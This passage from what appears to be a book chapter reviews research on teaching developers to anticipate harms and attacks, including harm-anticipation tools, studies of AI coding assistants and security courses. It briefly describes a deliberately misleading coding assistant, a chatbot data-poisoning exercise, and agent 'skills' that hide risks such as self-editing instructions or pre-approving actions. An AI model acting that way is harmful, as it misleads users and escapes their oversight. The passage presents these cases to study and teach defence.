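Unlike the previous two experiments, *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gave participants another task without the tool. The tool, also called Farsight, is for people who build AI applications by writing a prompt, the instructions that a language model follows. It appears beside the prompt as they work and displays news reports about AI incidents relevant to the planned application. A language model also suggests how people might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. Users can explore and edit these suggestions in a branching diagram, which a simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out.

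The researchers recruited 42 Google employees and assigned them, largely at random, to three groups of 14. Everyone first had up to ten minutes to list, without help, harms that a program for summarising emails might cause. They then had up to 25 minutes to do the same for a program that detects abusive text, using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide, depending on their group. The guide combined Microsoft's questions about potential harms with a published list of harm types. Finally, everyone worked without help again, on a program for summarising articles.

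People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and people who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Both gains are large compared with the variation between participants (Cohen's d of 1.21 and 1.27, where researchers usually call 0.8 large). People who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. All three groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone does not explain the gains. However, Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people out, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

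A longer list isn't necessarily better, especially as the instructions asked for as many harms as possible. Seven raters therefore scored how likely and how severe the harms were, and the average scores did not change. But the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Because the scores were so inconsistent, we can't tell whether the additional harms were as good as the others.

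The researchers told everyone to look for harms, and the final task followed immediately and closely resembled the first. The results show that a short session with a tool can improve people's answers to the question "What could go wrong?", but not that they will ask it themselves. Asking it is the harder part for many builders. While designing Farsight, the researchers interviewed ten other Google employees, and none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing prompts.

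### Harms and attacks

Looking for harms is also different from looking for attacks. Looking for harms means asking who might get hurt, while looking for attacks means asking who might want the system to misbehave and how they could make it do so. The builder of the spam filter might list "small businesses lose their invoices" as a harm and respond by making the filter more accurate. To find the attack, the builder would also have to notice that one person can open sixty accounts. Many harms involve no attacker. For example, Farsight's suggestions for a mathematics tutor included students feeling left behind because they do not use the tutor.

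Anticipating harms and thinking like an attacker overlap when the harm comes from people misusing a system. After using either version of Farsight, more participants considered how scammers or hackers might exploit the program, and the increase was larger than with the written guide. This is a step towards adversarial thinking, but participants only had to state who would suffer and how, not what the attacker would do or whether the attack would work. A list of harms may still be a good place to start, since a builder who has written down a harm such as lost invoices can ask who would benefit from it. The experiment did not test whether people go on to ask this.

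*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system for finding harms. The researchers paired the people an AI system might affect with the errors it might make, wrote a short scenario for each pair, and asked crowdworkers and a language model to describe the consequences. This produced 4,113 examples of harm for five applications. Nine professionals who reviewed the examples believed they had found harms they would not have thought of themselves, but noted that the system replaces inventing harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. The researchers did not test what anyone could do afterwards without the system, so the results cannot be compared with Farsight's.

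Newer research on such tools has also focused on what people produce while using them. *RiskLens* (2026), which presents another tool for assessing AI risks, describes the earlier ones as valuable because they make possible consequences concrete enough for designers to examine. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. AI help improved teams' assessments of a chatbot companion but not of a system for allocating donor kidneys, perhaps because the second requires more expertise. If so, AI suggestions may also be of limited use for finding attacks that depend on the details of an unusual system.

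### AI coding assistants

Many developers now get most of their suggestions from AI assistants that write code. Early research on how these assistants affect security had mixed results, which Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*. Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave GitHub Copilot tasks that invited security flaws, and about 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it generated were vulnerable. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023) with 47 people, those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found at most a small increase in critical bugs among 58 people, and Asare and colleagues (2024) found that Copilot users did better on harder tasks.

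These studies are dated, because the assistants they tested are several generations old. Whether developers check the code they receive is still an open question, which Park, Park and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested in *Aware but Unprepared*. They trained an assistant to suggest insecure code and gave it to 61 undergraduates in a security class, 51 of whom had already completed a security course. The students were given two short Python tasks that didn't mention security, and they could change or reject any suggestion.

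The first task was to encrypt data. The assistant suggested a method called ECB, which reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of output. The second task was to run system commands, and the assistant suggested a setting that can let an attacker add their own commands. The suggested code ran without errors in both tasks. Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure encryption code and 60 the insecure command code.

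Before the tasks, 31 of the students had said that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption code. The other three were the only students who avoided it, and Park and colleagues suggest that scepticism may be a useful first step. Three students are too few to show this, because all three would come from the distrustful group about one time in eight even if distrust made no difference.

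This is a good test of unprompted detection, and it shows how much students' behaviour can differ from their stated concern. It does not show how often students submit insecure code with an ordinary assistant, because the researchers designed this one to mislead. Some students may also have judged the command setting harmless in an exercise, since it is dangerous only when a program accepts untrusted input.

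Park and colleagues conclude that the students had the knowledge but did not apply it. To establish this, they would have needed a second group told to look for flaws. Without one, we don't know how many of the 58 would have recognised ECB as weak, since a student can pass a security course without knowing that it is.

Afterwards, each student received a report that explained the flaws in their code. Among the 21 who answered surveys before and after, the number who distrusted the security of AI-generated code rose from 10 to 15. The researchers did not set another programming task. Most of the distrustful students had submitted insecure code, so greater distrust is weak evidence that they will write more secure code next time.

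### Training developers to instruct an assistant

Kharma and colleagues tried to change what developers ask an assistant for. Twelve developers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to build part of a system for managing user accounts, writing their prompts however they liked. They then received training on where in a system each kind of protection belongs, and a prompt template that required them to state the function they wanted, the software versions, the rules on access and input, and their security assumptions. They used the template to build a second set of features, starting again from the same almost empty project.

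Two of the paper's authors reviewed all 24 programs. The number of weaknesses fell from 162 before the training to 111 after it. The researchers also weighted each weakness by severity, from 4 points for a critical one to 1 for a minor one, and the weighted total fell 38.2 per cent, from 432 to 267. Critical weaknesses fell 79.2 per cent, from 24 to 5. Nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse.

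The improvement was uneven across the seven most common kinds of weakness.

| Kind of weakness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Login, passwords and account recovery | 47 | 26 |
| Who may see or change what | 30 | 14 |
| Logs and error messages that reveal too much | 28 | 20 |
| Secrets, sensitive data and encryption | 16 | 15 |
| Resistance to overload and abuse | 13 | 15 |
| Configuration and debugging features | 12 | 8 |
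| Sessions and browser requests | 8 | 8 |

The training had emphasised the top two rows, which improved the most in absolute numbers. A developer can also address these problems by stating a rule in the prompt, such as "only the owner may open this document". Resistance to abuse did not improve. That row most resembles the spam filter's weakness, since both involve overusing a feature that anyone may use.

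The second programs were safer, but the study can't show that the training was the cause, because no group went without it. By then, every developer had built similar features with the same assistant and might have done better the second time even without the training. Half of them did the two sets of tasks in the opposite order, which controls for one set being easier but not for practice, because everyone did their first set before the training.

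A comparison group could considerably change the interpretation of this result. The average severity score fell from 36 points to 22.25, a drop of 13.75. Suppose developers who received no training had gone from 36 to 29 on their second attempt. Practice would then account for 7 points of the drop, leaving 6.75, about half, for the training. Kharma and colleagues therefore describe their result as an association, not proof of cause. They also acknowledge that they reviewed the programs themselves, which may have introduced bias.

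The training may also have worked partly as a security request, since the developers learned from it what the researchers cared about. In the password experiments, a single sentence could have a large effect, even when freelancers used AI assistants. A better test would have three groups: one given the full training, one given a one-sentence request for secure code, and one given neither. If the request worked as well as the training, employers could save the cost of a course.

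The developers also had the template in front of them during the second round, so the results show how safe their programs were with the tool, not what they would do without it a month later. Even with the template, their programs contained an average of about nine weaknesses each.

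## Courses and contests that teach people to attack

A warning or a template can help while it is on the screen, but a course is worthwhile only if students think differently after it ends. Judging what a course adds also requires knowing what people can do without one.

### What beginners can already do

The plagiarism exercise described earlier was one of seven that Young and Krishnamurthi set in an introductory programming course at Brown University in autumn 2020. The class started with 122 students and ended with 114. Most were in their first year and had studied little or no security. For each exercise they read an article and wrote up to three paragraphs about a real system, such as a recommendation service or the class's online forum. They received little teaching on the subject beyond one class discussion and short written comments.

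Young and Krishnamurthi scored a sample of the answers to each exercise. They recorded whether an answer considered other people's aims and experiences or found an unintended use of the system, and whether it mentioned earlier homework.

| What students had to do | Answers sampled | Considered other people or unintended uses | Mentioned earlier homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick a plagiarism detector | 25 | 5 | 0 |
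| Explain how pooling opinions can go wrong | 25 | 22 | 0 |
| Test how websites handle unusual names | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| Find YouTube searches that mean the same but give different results | 24 | 19 | 1 |
| Describe whose assumptions a popular app imposes | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Find ways to abuse the class forum | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Describe how user profiles can harm people | 20 | 15 | 2 |

Some of the answers were very good. The forum marked staff with a yellow star, and one student realised that anyone could pass for staff by adding a star emoji to their surname. Another wrote that a few very active users can skew what a recommendation system learns, because they supply much of its data. This is essentially the attack on the spam filter described earlier, and the student found it long before being able to build such a system. But the student had already read in the question that pooled opinions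 can go wrong.

The third column overstates how often students found attacks, because an answer could also count for showing empathy, such as by considering left-handed people who struggle with an app's buttons. Young and Krishnamurthi tried to score empathy and misuse separately but could not reliably agree on which answers showed which.

The last column is their evidence on transfer. Only 6 of the 163 sampled answers mentioned earlier homework. Transfer may have been more common than that, since the instructions asked for short answers and students can use an idea without saying where they learned it. For example, more students tried unusual characters in the exercise on names than in the earlier one on plagiarism. But they rarely went beyond what a question asked. In the exercise on apps, none of the 20 sampled groups tested an app by posing as a different kind of user.

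The students' answers got worse towards the end of the course, when they also complained that the work had become repetitive. This is a problem for training that relies on repetition to build a habit.

These students were analysing other people's systems, whereas *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* (Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee, 2025) studied students working on a program of their own. Fifteen computer science students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each spent an hour modifying a text adventure game while thinking aloud. The game prints a passcode when a player stops, and the player types it in later to resume. In the version the students received, the passcode was the name of the current level, so a player who knew the name of a later level could skip to it. The students were told that players would try to cheat and that they should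 prevent it, but not how players might cheat.

Thirteen of the 15 students noticed at least one weakness or possible attack, and the same 13 designed some defence. Eight tried an attack. One typed in the name of a late level, went straight to it and concluded that the game was "very easy to cheat". The defences were often weak. Three students disguised the passcode by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, a method that a player could work out from a single example. Jensen and colleagues did not score the quality of the defences because they wanted to know whether students thought about threats at all.

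The other two students ignored the threat despite the instructions. One considered what would happen if somebody started a million games, but decided nobody would be crazy enough to do it. The builder of the spam filter makes the same mistake by assuming nobody would use sixty accounts.

When Jensen and colleagues asked the students to describe the task in their own words, nine did not mention security or cheating. The only two students who had taken a cryptography course were among the nine, but one of them later protected the passcode with a strong modern cipher, so how students describe a task may matter less than what they do.

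All 15 students received the warning about cheating, which was in effect a request to think about security. Without a comparison group that received no warning, there is no way to tell how many of the 13 would have thought about cheating unprompted. Jensen and colleagues do not claim that the students would think this way outside the exercise.

### Does attacking other programs improve your own?

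Teachers who ask students to write attacks usually hope the students will go on to write safer programs. *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, 2015) compared the two skills in a security course at New York University. Each of 75 students had a week to write a monitor, a program that sits between a user and a file and blocks anything the user doesn't have permission to do to the file, such as reading or overwriting it. The students then received copies of one another's monitors and had another week to write programs that got past them.

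Hooshangi and colleagues ran each of the 325 valid attack programs against each of the 61 working monitors. The weakest attack defeated 23 per cent of the monitors and the strongest 92 per cent. The most powerful attacks exploited an assumption that the monitor's author had not noticed making. For example, some students stored permissions once for the whole program instead of separately for each file. Such a monitor works while the user has one file open, but an attacker can open two, turn on reading for the first and then read the second without permission.

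Students who wrote good monitors also tended to write good attacks, but many good attackers had written poor monitors. Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that courses may therefore do better to emphasise defence. The result shows that people who can break other people's programs can't always write safe ones. But the students finished their monitors before they wrote any attacks, so the result is not evidence that practice at attacking fails to help.

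To find out whether attacking improves defence, the researchers would have needed a second monitor from each student after the attacks, and a comparison group that had skipped them. They left testing students on a second, different monitor to future work. Good defenders could also have attacked well because they were better programmers in general.

Students who managed to break their own monitors had usually written bad ones. A monitor with more flaws is easier for anyone to break, including its author, so this pattern doesn't show that self-criticism goes with poor work.

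### Two hours of game theory

Another approach is to teach students to predict what an opponent will do. Hamman's textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* illustrates this with a game of hide-and-seek. One player hides money in one of four boxes in a row, and the other gets one guess. If the hider chooses at random, the seeker wins 25 per cent of the time, but people rarely do. If most hiders avoid the two end boxes because they seem too obvious, a seeker who expects this will choose a middle box and win about half the time. A hider who foresees that will use an end box.

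Each step adds one level of reasoning about the other player. According to *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, attackers tend to start a level above defenders because they have to think about the defender from the outset. Defenders think first about what they are protecting and often make the predictable choice.

*Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students* reports that two hours of basic game theory significantly improved students' ability to anticipate other people's strategic actions. Hamman and four colleagues tested the students before and after the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from practice with the questions, but two hours is a short time to teach for any real improvement. The paper also suggests that the lessons may make students more alert to human opponents in their later work. Such alertness would be closer to a habit, which the test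 of strategic reasoning did not measure. In a later presentation, Hamman (2020) reported that students reacted positively, which is a reason to offer the lessons again but not evidence of what students learned.

The skill would help the email company foresee how a rival might get around its rule against new accounts. It would help less with noticing the report button because, as Fred Schneider pointed out, game theory starts from a known list of moves.

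### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Many security contests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a prepared system to recover a hidden string. In Build It, Break It, Fix It, teams also write the system. Its organisers wanted to test competing claims about what makes software secure. According to *Build It Break It Fix It* (2016), some specialists recommend safer programming languages, while others favour training, tools that search code for flaws, or libraries that are hard to misuse. Researchers can compare the results because many teams write the same program.

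Each team first has about two weeks to write a program, and scores points for speed and features. The teams then receive one another's code and score points by demonstrating flaws in it, while the team that wrote the code loses points. Finally, teams can fix the flaws that others found in their programs. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) spent six months examining 94 programs from four contests for *Understanding security mistakes developers make*. Depending on the contest, teams had written a tamper-proof log, a link between a bank and its cash machines, or a database shared by several users. The programs contained 182 distinct vulnerabilities, which the researchers sorted by cause.

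| What went wrong | Programs affected (of 94) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The team never attempted a necessary protection | 47 (50%) | Encrypting messages without checking whether anyone had altered them |
| The team attempted it but misunderstood how it works | 53 (56%) | Using a fixed value where the encryption needs an unpredictable one |
| The team understood it but made a slip in the code | 20 (21%) | Comparing each message with a list of earlier ones, but never adding any to the list |

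In total, 78 per cent of the programs had at least one flaw that came from missing or misunderstanding a security concept. The mistake in the last row was a single forgotten line of code. An attacker who records an encrypted instruction to a bank can resend it without being able to read it. The team knew this and wrote a check for repeated messages, but without that line the list used by the check stayed empty, so every repeat passed.

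The teams mostly missed requirements that only become obvious from the attacker's side. In the banking task, 11 of 27 programs leaked information through the length of their encrypted messages. If the replies to refused and successful withdrawals have different lengths, an eavesdropper can tell them apart. The attacker can then work out an account's balance by requesting withdrawals of different sizes and watching which ones succeed. The teams had encrypted the messages, as a request for security would have led them to do, but had not asked what an attacker could learn from their length.

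Inattention does not explain these failures well, since every team knew that rivals would attack its program and first prize could be $4,000. About three-quarters of the teams entered the contest as the final project of an online course sequence that covered software security and cryptography. Participants had an average of 8.9 years' experience in software development. Their results suggest that even trained and motivated people often lack the skill to find less obvious threats. The results do not show how much the courses helped, because Votipka and colleagues did not compare these teams with similar people who had taken no course.

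The attackers missed things too. An average of 27 teams took part in each contest, all with access to the source code, and together they exploited about 140 of the 182 vulnerabilities. The researchers found the other 42. Rival teams exploited 97 per cent of the simple slips but only 71 per cent of the flaws that came from missing or misunderstood concepts. Some of those flaws are hard to exploit even once noticed, and the rules required a working demonstration. But teams probably also overlooked flaws in other programs when they had not understood the concepts involved in their own.

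Votipka and colleagues found that teams that kept their security code in one place made an estimated 0.36 times as many slips as teams that repeated it throughout the program (interval 0.17 to 0.76). This is good engineering practice and doesn't require thinking about attackers. It also applies only to slips, which were the least common problem. For the other problems, they recommend teaching that concentrates on the less intuitive concepts, such as detecting whether someone has altered a message.

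Lecture slides in UC San Diego's *Build It, Break It, Fix It* reproduce a chart in which programs written in C or C++ tended to have higher "ship scores". Teams in the contest earn these scores for what they deliver before anyone attacks it, so a high score is not evidence that a program is secure.

### Exercises in attacking machine learning

Far fewer studies have tested exercises about ML. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe two in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. For the first, they surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a conference for women in cybersecurity and an online network for students and alumni of their university. They concluded that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on ML, but that people with a background in ML were not.

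The counts Kakkad and colleagues published do not support this. They used Fisher's exact test, which adds the probability of the observed result to the probabilities of all other results that are no more likely. But they calculated only the probability of the observed result, which makes an association look much stronger than it is. The full test gives a p-value of about 0.80 for work experience in security, where they report 0.017, and about 0.07 for education in security, where they report 0.035.

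The answers do not clearly fit the expected pattern. One of the seven people with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to ML, compared with three of the five without one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real association, so the larger surveys of practitioners are a better guide.

For the second study, Kakkad and colleagues wrote two capture-the-flag exercises and tested them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. They advertised for security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts and paid each student $50 for an hour. Fourteen of the 15 had used a capture-the-flag platform before. Ten specialised in information security and only two in AI, so as a group they were unlike most ML practitioners.

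In the first exercise, players trained a bakery's text classifier by typing example sentences until it recognised six products with at least 80 per cent confidence. Twelve students succeeded within the 15 minutes allowed. The exercise teaches that users' messages can change a model, but training a model to recognise products correctly is not an attack.

The second exercise was a real case of data poisoning. The bakery now had a chatbot that kept learning from its customers' messages. Players had to send messages to make it mistake the best-selling cookie for something else, so that nobody could order it. The rival with sixty accounts does much the same to the spam filter. None of the 15 students solved the exercise, although eight of them said 15 minutes was the right amount of time. Because nobody solved it, the results can't show which students understood poisoning. Students may have needed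 more time or an easier version.

The other measures were of students' opinions. After the exercises, more students rejected the statement that ML and security are unrelated, and more thought capture-the-flag contests were a good way to learn about ML. They became slightly less convinced that such contests are a good way to learn about security. Kakkad and colleagues conclude that the approach engages students' interest in attacks on ML. That is plausible, but these students had volunteered because they liked security contests, so their interest was never in doubt. Players were also following the story's instructions to sabotage the chatbot, so even a perfect score would not have shown that someone building such a chatbot would worry about its customers.

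### Judging add-ons for AI agents

*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a newer course that taught 22 students at the University of Washington Tacoma to assess "skills", add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do. A skill is a folder of written instructions and settings, sometimes with a short program. Many people who use agents now have to decide whether to install one. Installing it gives the agent standing permission to follow those instructions until the user removes the skill. Wen and colleagues therefore treat installation as a decision about authority, in which the user has to ask what the agent will be allowed to do.

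The students examined three skills, each with a harmless program and a risk hidden in the instructions or settings. One skill saved assignment reminders by adding them to its own instruction file, where they could change how the agent behaved in later sessions. Another reduced the number of confirmations with an instruction to treat related follow-up actions as already approved. The students recommended approving each skill, requiring changes to it or rejecting it. They then ran a program that scans skills for known risks and revised their recommendations.

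Wen and colleagues noticed that the students knew how to review code, but tended to declare a skill safe once its code looked harmless. The students were taking cybersecurity courses and had been asked to look for risks, yet they did not inspect instructions written in ordinary English the same way until the teacher guided them. This is only a classroom observation, without counts, but it is a clear example of people failing to apply what they know to a new kind of system.

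Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the lesson. Their average confidence in deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill rose from 3.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. In written answers before the lesson, only one student mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six said that a reviewer must check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. Wen and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of confidence, not learning. This is wise, because confidence in making the decision was already the highest of the four ratings before the lesson, when students still tended to look only at the code.

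The researchers did not collect the students' worksheets as data, although the first and revised recommendations in them would have been much better evidence. All three skills also carried a risk, so the exercise could not show whether students would raise false alarms about safe ones. Wen and colleagues plan a larger study that collects the worksheets and tests students on skills they have not seen.

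### How far up the scale the evidence goes

On the four-step scale from stated concern to a lasting habit, none of these results gets past prompted detection.

| Study | Highest step measured | Does it last? | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Krishnamurthi | Prompted detection | Not tested | 6 of 163 answers mentioned earlier homework |
| Jensen and colleagues | Prompted detection, after a warning about cheating | Not tested | Not tested |
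| Hooshangi and colleagues | Prompted detection | Not tested | Left to future work |
| Game theory lessons | Predicting an opponent when asked, which is part of prompted detection | No evidence reported | No evidence reported |
| Votipka and colleagues | Prompted detection, with prizes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kakkad and colleagues, survey | Stated concern | Not applicable | Not applicable |
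| Kakkad and colleagues, exercises | Prompted detection, which no student achieved for poisoning | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Stated concern and confidence | Not tested | Planned |

A security course reminds students to look for attacks, so teachers have to measure outside the course whether students notice attacks unprompted. Young and Krishnamurthi would like to know whether students who take their course and later design a face recognition system will be more likely than students who did not take it to see the possible harms at the outset, test the system on a wide range of people and speak up about what they find. They could not answer this with homework from a single term.

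The spam filter task suggested earlier would suit such a test. Half of a programming class, chosen at random, would take a short course on attacks, and six months later a different teacher would set everyone the task. If 20 per cent of untrained students and 40 per cent of trained ones raised the problem of false reports, the test would need about 80 students in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is more than any of these courses enrolled, so several universities would probably have to run the test together.

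## Trials inside working organisations

A trial inside an organisation can show whether people keep looking for attacks when other work competes for their time. Unlike students, whose course ends with the term, employees return from training to the same product, managers and deadlines. The longest series of such trials comes from Charles Weir, a researcher at Lancaster University who once led the technical work on a mobile payment system.

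### Workshops for development teams

Weir and his colleagues wanted an affordable programme that worked without a security specialist. *Developer Cyber Essentials* (Weir, Blair and colleagues, 2018) describes the first trials, in three organisations. The programme starts with a game in which developers play product managers, who decide what a development team works on. They choose among security improvements with different costs, then learn which attacks their choices would have stopped. In a second session, the team lists who might attack its own product and how. The facilitator then holds follow-up meetings about once a month, partly to remind people about security. Each organisation needed about 15 hours of the facilitator's time, including preparation, and 20 to 70 hours of staff time in total.

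One of the three was a company of about 50 people that sells software to large organisations. *Light-touch Interventions to Improve Software Development Security*, by Weir, Blair and colleagues, follows its developers in detail. About 15 of them attended the first two sessions. They had thought of security as correcting their own code line by line. During the second session they realised that some of their customers competed with each other, so one customer might want to see another's data. They started checking more carefully who could access what. They also began using a program that looks for known flaws in components written by other people.

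The idea about competing customers is a good example of adversarial thinking. The builder of a spam filter has to think the same way to see that one small business might want to block another's mail. One developer admitted having "never really thought about 'who would'" attack the product. But the facilitator had asked that question, so the developers did not spot the threat unprompted.

The second organisation, a tiny start-up that gives young people work experience, changed the design of a website so that it no longer stored visitors' form entries in a local database. The third was an experienced team at a multinational company, where Weir and colleagues could not attribute any concrete change to the workshops. The team identified two problems, physical access to its computers and its relationship with the company's security department, but none of the participants had the authority to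 solve them.

Developers at the software company rated the process a little under 3 out of 5 for effectiveness. The company's lead architect said that security work had taken most of the time set aside for improving the product's structure, leaving less for speed and code quality. The company also tried its own idea of having one developer plant security flaws for the others to find. This kept security in people's minds, but the developer planting the flaws disliked the job and the team suspended the experiment.

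Weir, Becker and colleagues interviewed people from the three organisations again after twelve months and concluded in *Interventions for Long Term Software Security* that the improvements had lasted. Most of the studies described so far covered a much shorter period. However, it is easier to learn from interviews whether a team still uses a component checker than whether its members notice a new kind of attack on a new feature.

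### Which teams gained most

*Incorporating software security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2022) reports on a larger trial with 88 developers in eight further organisations, including a government department, a small surveying company and a supplier to commodity traders. The researchers trained one or two people in each organisation to lead the sessions themselves. The sessions took about five hours. In the second session, participants answered one question about their current project: "Who might do what bad thing to whom?" They then voted with coloured dots on which threats were most likely and which would do most damage.

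In a third session, new to this trial, participants considered how dealing with each main threat would benefit the organisation, because product managers often ignore warnings of disaster. The participants came up with 50 selling points. One web company, for example, started offering its clients gold, silver and bronze security packages.

The researchers interviewed some members of each team before the workshops and again about three months after the workshops began. They scored each team from 0 to 4 on two activities, assessing threats and involving product managers in security decisions. A team scored 0 if nobody mentioned the activity, 1 if people knew of it, 2 if they planned to do it, 3 if they had done it and 4 if they did it in every new project. The number of teams that assessed threats rose from two to six, though only one did so in every project.

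| Teams | Number | Average gain in assessing threats | Average gain in involving product managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little security experience | 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Moderate experience | 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Much experience | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Led by a line manager | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Led by a security specialist | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Led by a developer | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weir and colleagues conclude that teams with little security experience gained most, as in the earlier trials. This is plausible, partly because a team that already scores 3 can gain only one point. But the published averages are consistent only if line managers led both of the inexperienced teams. The other two teams led by line managers had moderate experience, and they also gained an average of 3 points in assessing threats. The manager's involvement may therefore have mattered as much as the team's inexperience, since managers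 can schedule a new activity without the permission developers usually need. Eight teams are too few to separate the two explanations.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gains. To avoid leading people, the interviewers did not ask directly about either activity, so a team that assessed threats without mentioning it scored 0. After a workshop on threats, the same people would be more likely to mention them. The second interview also asked people what they had changed because of the workshops, which encourages them to think of something.

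Weir and his co-authors were surprised that every team could produce a list of threats with almost no guidance. The question on the flipchart seems to have worked much like the one-sentence security requests in the password experiments. The researchers call the lists adequate but acknowledge that they could not check whether the lists were complete or accurate. They also have no evidence that the products became more secure.

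### When the researcher is also the trainer

The Weir trials are a form of action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while studying it. The method suits the early development of a programme, because researchers can see what confuses people and change it, but it is a weak way to find out how well the programme works. Weir invented the game, led the sessions in the first three organisations and helped to judge the results. Participants who enjoyed working with him might also have been reluctant to tell him that nothing had changed.

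None of the trials had a comparison group, because the researchers considered it impractical to follow a second team. They estimated what would have happened anyway from the first interviews and the team leaders' existing plans. At the software company, they gave the workshops no credit for a plan to study one common type of web flaw with each release, because the leaders had already been considering it. That was careful, but this method accounts only for plans that people mentioned. A company that agrees to security workshops is probably already becoming more interested in security, and might have made other changes within a few months even without the workshops.

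A waiting list would solve much of this problem. Researchers could recruit 40 teams and give the workshops to 20 chosen at random, then to the rest six months later. Just before the second group started, testers who did not know which teams had been trained could examine a recent feature from each team. Every company would still get the workshops, and nobody would have to rely on the trainer's opinion.

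### Threat modelling in New York City

In 2017, researchers trained staff at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. *The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, reports on 25 people, more than a third of the organisation's workforce. Most were security engineers, security analysts or network administrators, and the rest were managers and support staff. They had worked in information technology for almost 15 years on average, but none had applied a formal method of threat modelling. They defended systems for a living, so the results are weak evidence about people who build products.

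The training began with a one-hour class in which participants practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and an invented online shop. Each participant then spent an hour with the instructor applying the method to their own job. They stated their goal and identified the one asset on which everything else depended. They listed what that asset needed to work, how each of those things could fail, and who or what could make it fail. Finally, they planned defences. During this exercise, an administrative worker with no technical role realised what could happen because anyone could open a certain wiki and shared drive.

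The participants proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, 33 per cent were new, 31 per cent improved on something the organisation already did and 36 per cent were already in place. Two senior leaders judged 16 of the 25 plans detailed enough to carry out immediately.

Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 said they used ideas from the training in their daily work, and 21 said they had put at least one of their measures into practice. Seven now assessed risks continually. Before the training, participants had typically assessed them only for audits and when approving new technology. Of the five who had not adopted the method, four said they were too busy. The researchers had been away for the whole month, so these answers are better evidence of a habit than answers given at the end of a class would be. However, they are still self-reported, and colleagues had meanwhile turned a meeting-room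 wall into a board of urgent security tasks, which reminded everyone of the subject.

Stevens and colleagues also examined the organisation's records 120 days after the study.

| Measure that participants proposed | What the organisation did | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| A second proof of identity at login | Required it for 80 accounts | It stopped attempts to take over 5 privileged accounts |
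| More monitoring | Put sensors on 1,331 unmonitored machines | The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| Paying outsiders to report flaws | Ran a 24-hour trial on one web service | 17 outsiders found 3 unknown flaws |

These are real benefits, and no other study in this section measured attacks. The figures show that the measures worked, but not that the training made people better at thinking about attacks. The organisation might have adopted the same measures, such as installing sensors, without the training, and there was no similar organisation to compare it with. Partway through the study, the city also created Cyber Command, which absorbed the office where the participants worked and may have had more money and authority to make changes.

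The measures were mostly standard advice. Stevens and colleagues consider this a finding, since the organisation complied with the official standards and still had these gaps. The training may have helped experienced people act on what they already knew and given them a way to argue for it with their managers.

### Why a product team kept its old routines

A large software company had a very different experience. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, followed seven small teams there, with 37 people across three continents, who made a web dashboard for business data. The company hired consultants for a penetration test, in which security experts attack a product to find its flaws. After two months the consultants reported 56 flaws, 24 of them critical. A month later they gave 23 of the staff a three-day workshop with hacking exercises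 and a group contest.

The developers enjoyed the workshop, and several called it an eye-opener. They had fixed 4 per cent of the flaws before the workshop and fixed about 77 per cent in the two months after. The workshop may have prompted the fixes, but the timing of the next release might also explain them.

Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 developers and managers. The interviewees said they were more aware of security but could not name any specific change in how they worked. Nobody could say who was responsible for the product's security. One of the seven teams had added a few general reminders to a checklist, such as one to consider whether a new feature created a vulnerability. The researchers found no other change to the developers' routines in the team's records.

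Türpe and colleagues trace the difference to how the company organised its work. Each reported flaw was an entry in the system that developers used for their daily tasks, and managers watched the total because they wanted to get the "number down". Undiscovered flaws had no entry. Managers ranked new features by their value to customers, who were not asking for security. They saw security as a general quality that developers should take care of. The developers got no extra time for it and expected no credit (one remarked that "if we did not do it, nobody would notice"), and they in effect left it to the managers.

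If consultants reported that strangers could misuse the report button on a company's spam filter, the company would record the problem, assign it to someone and fix it. A month later, the spam filter team might start ranking senders by how often people reply to them. Unless somebody has the job of asking who can open accounts and send replies, the team could repeat the mistake while believing it had fixed it.

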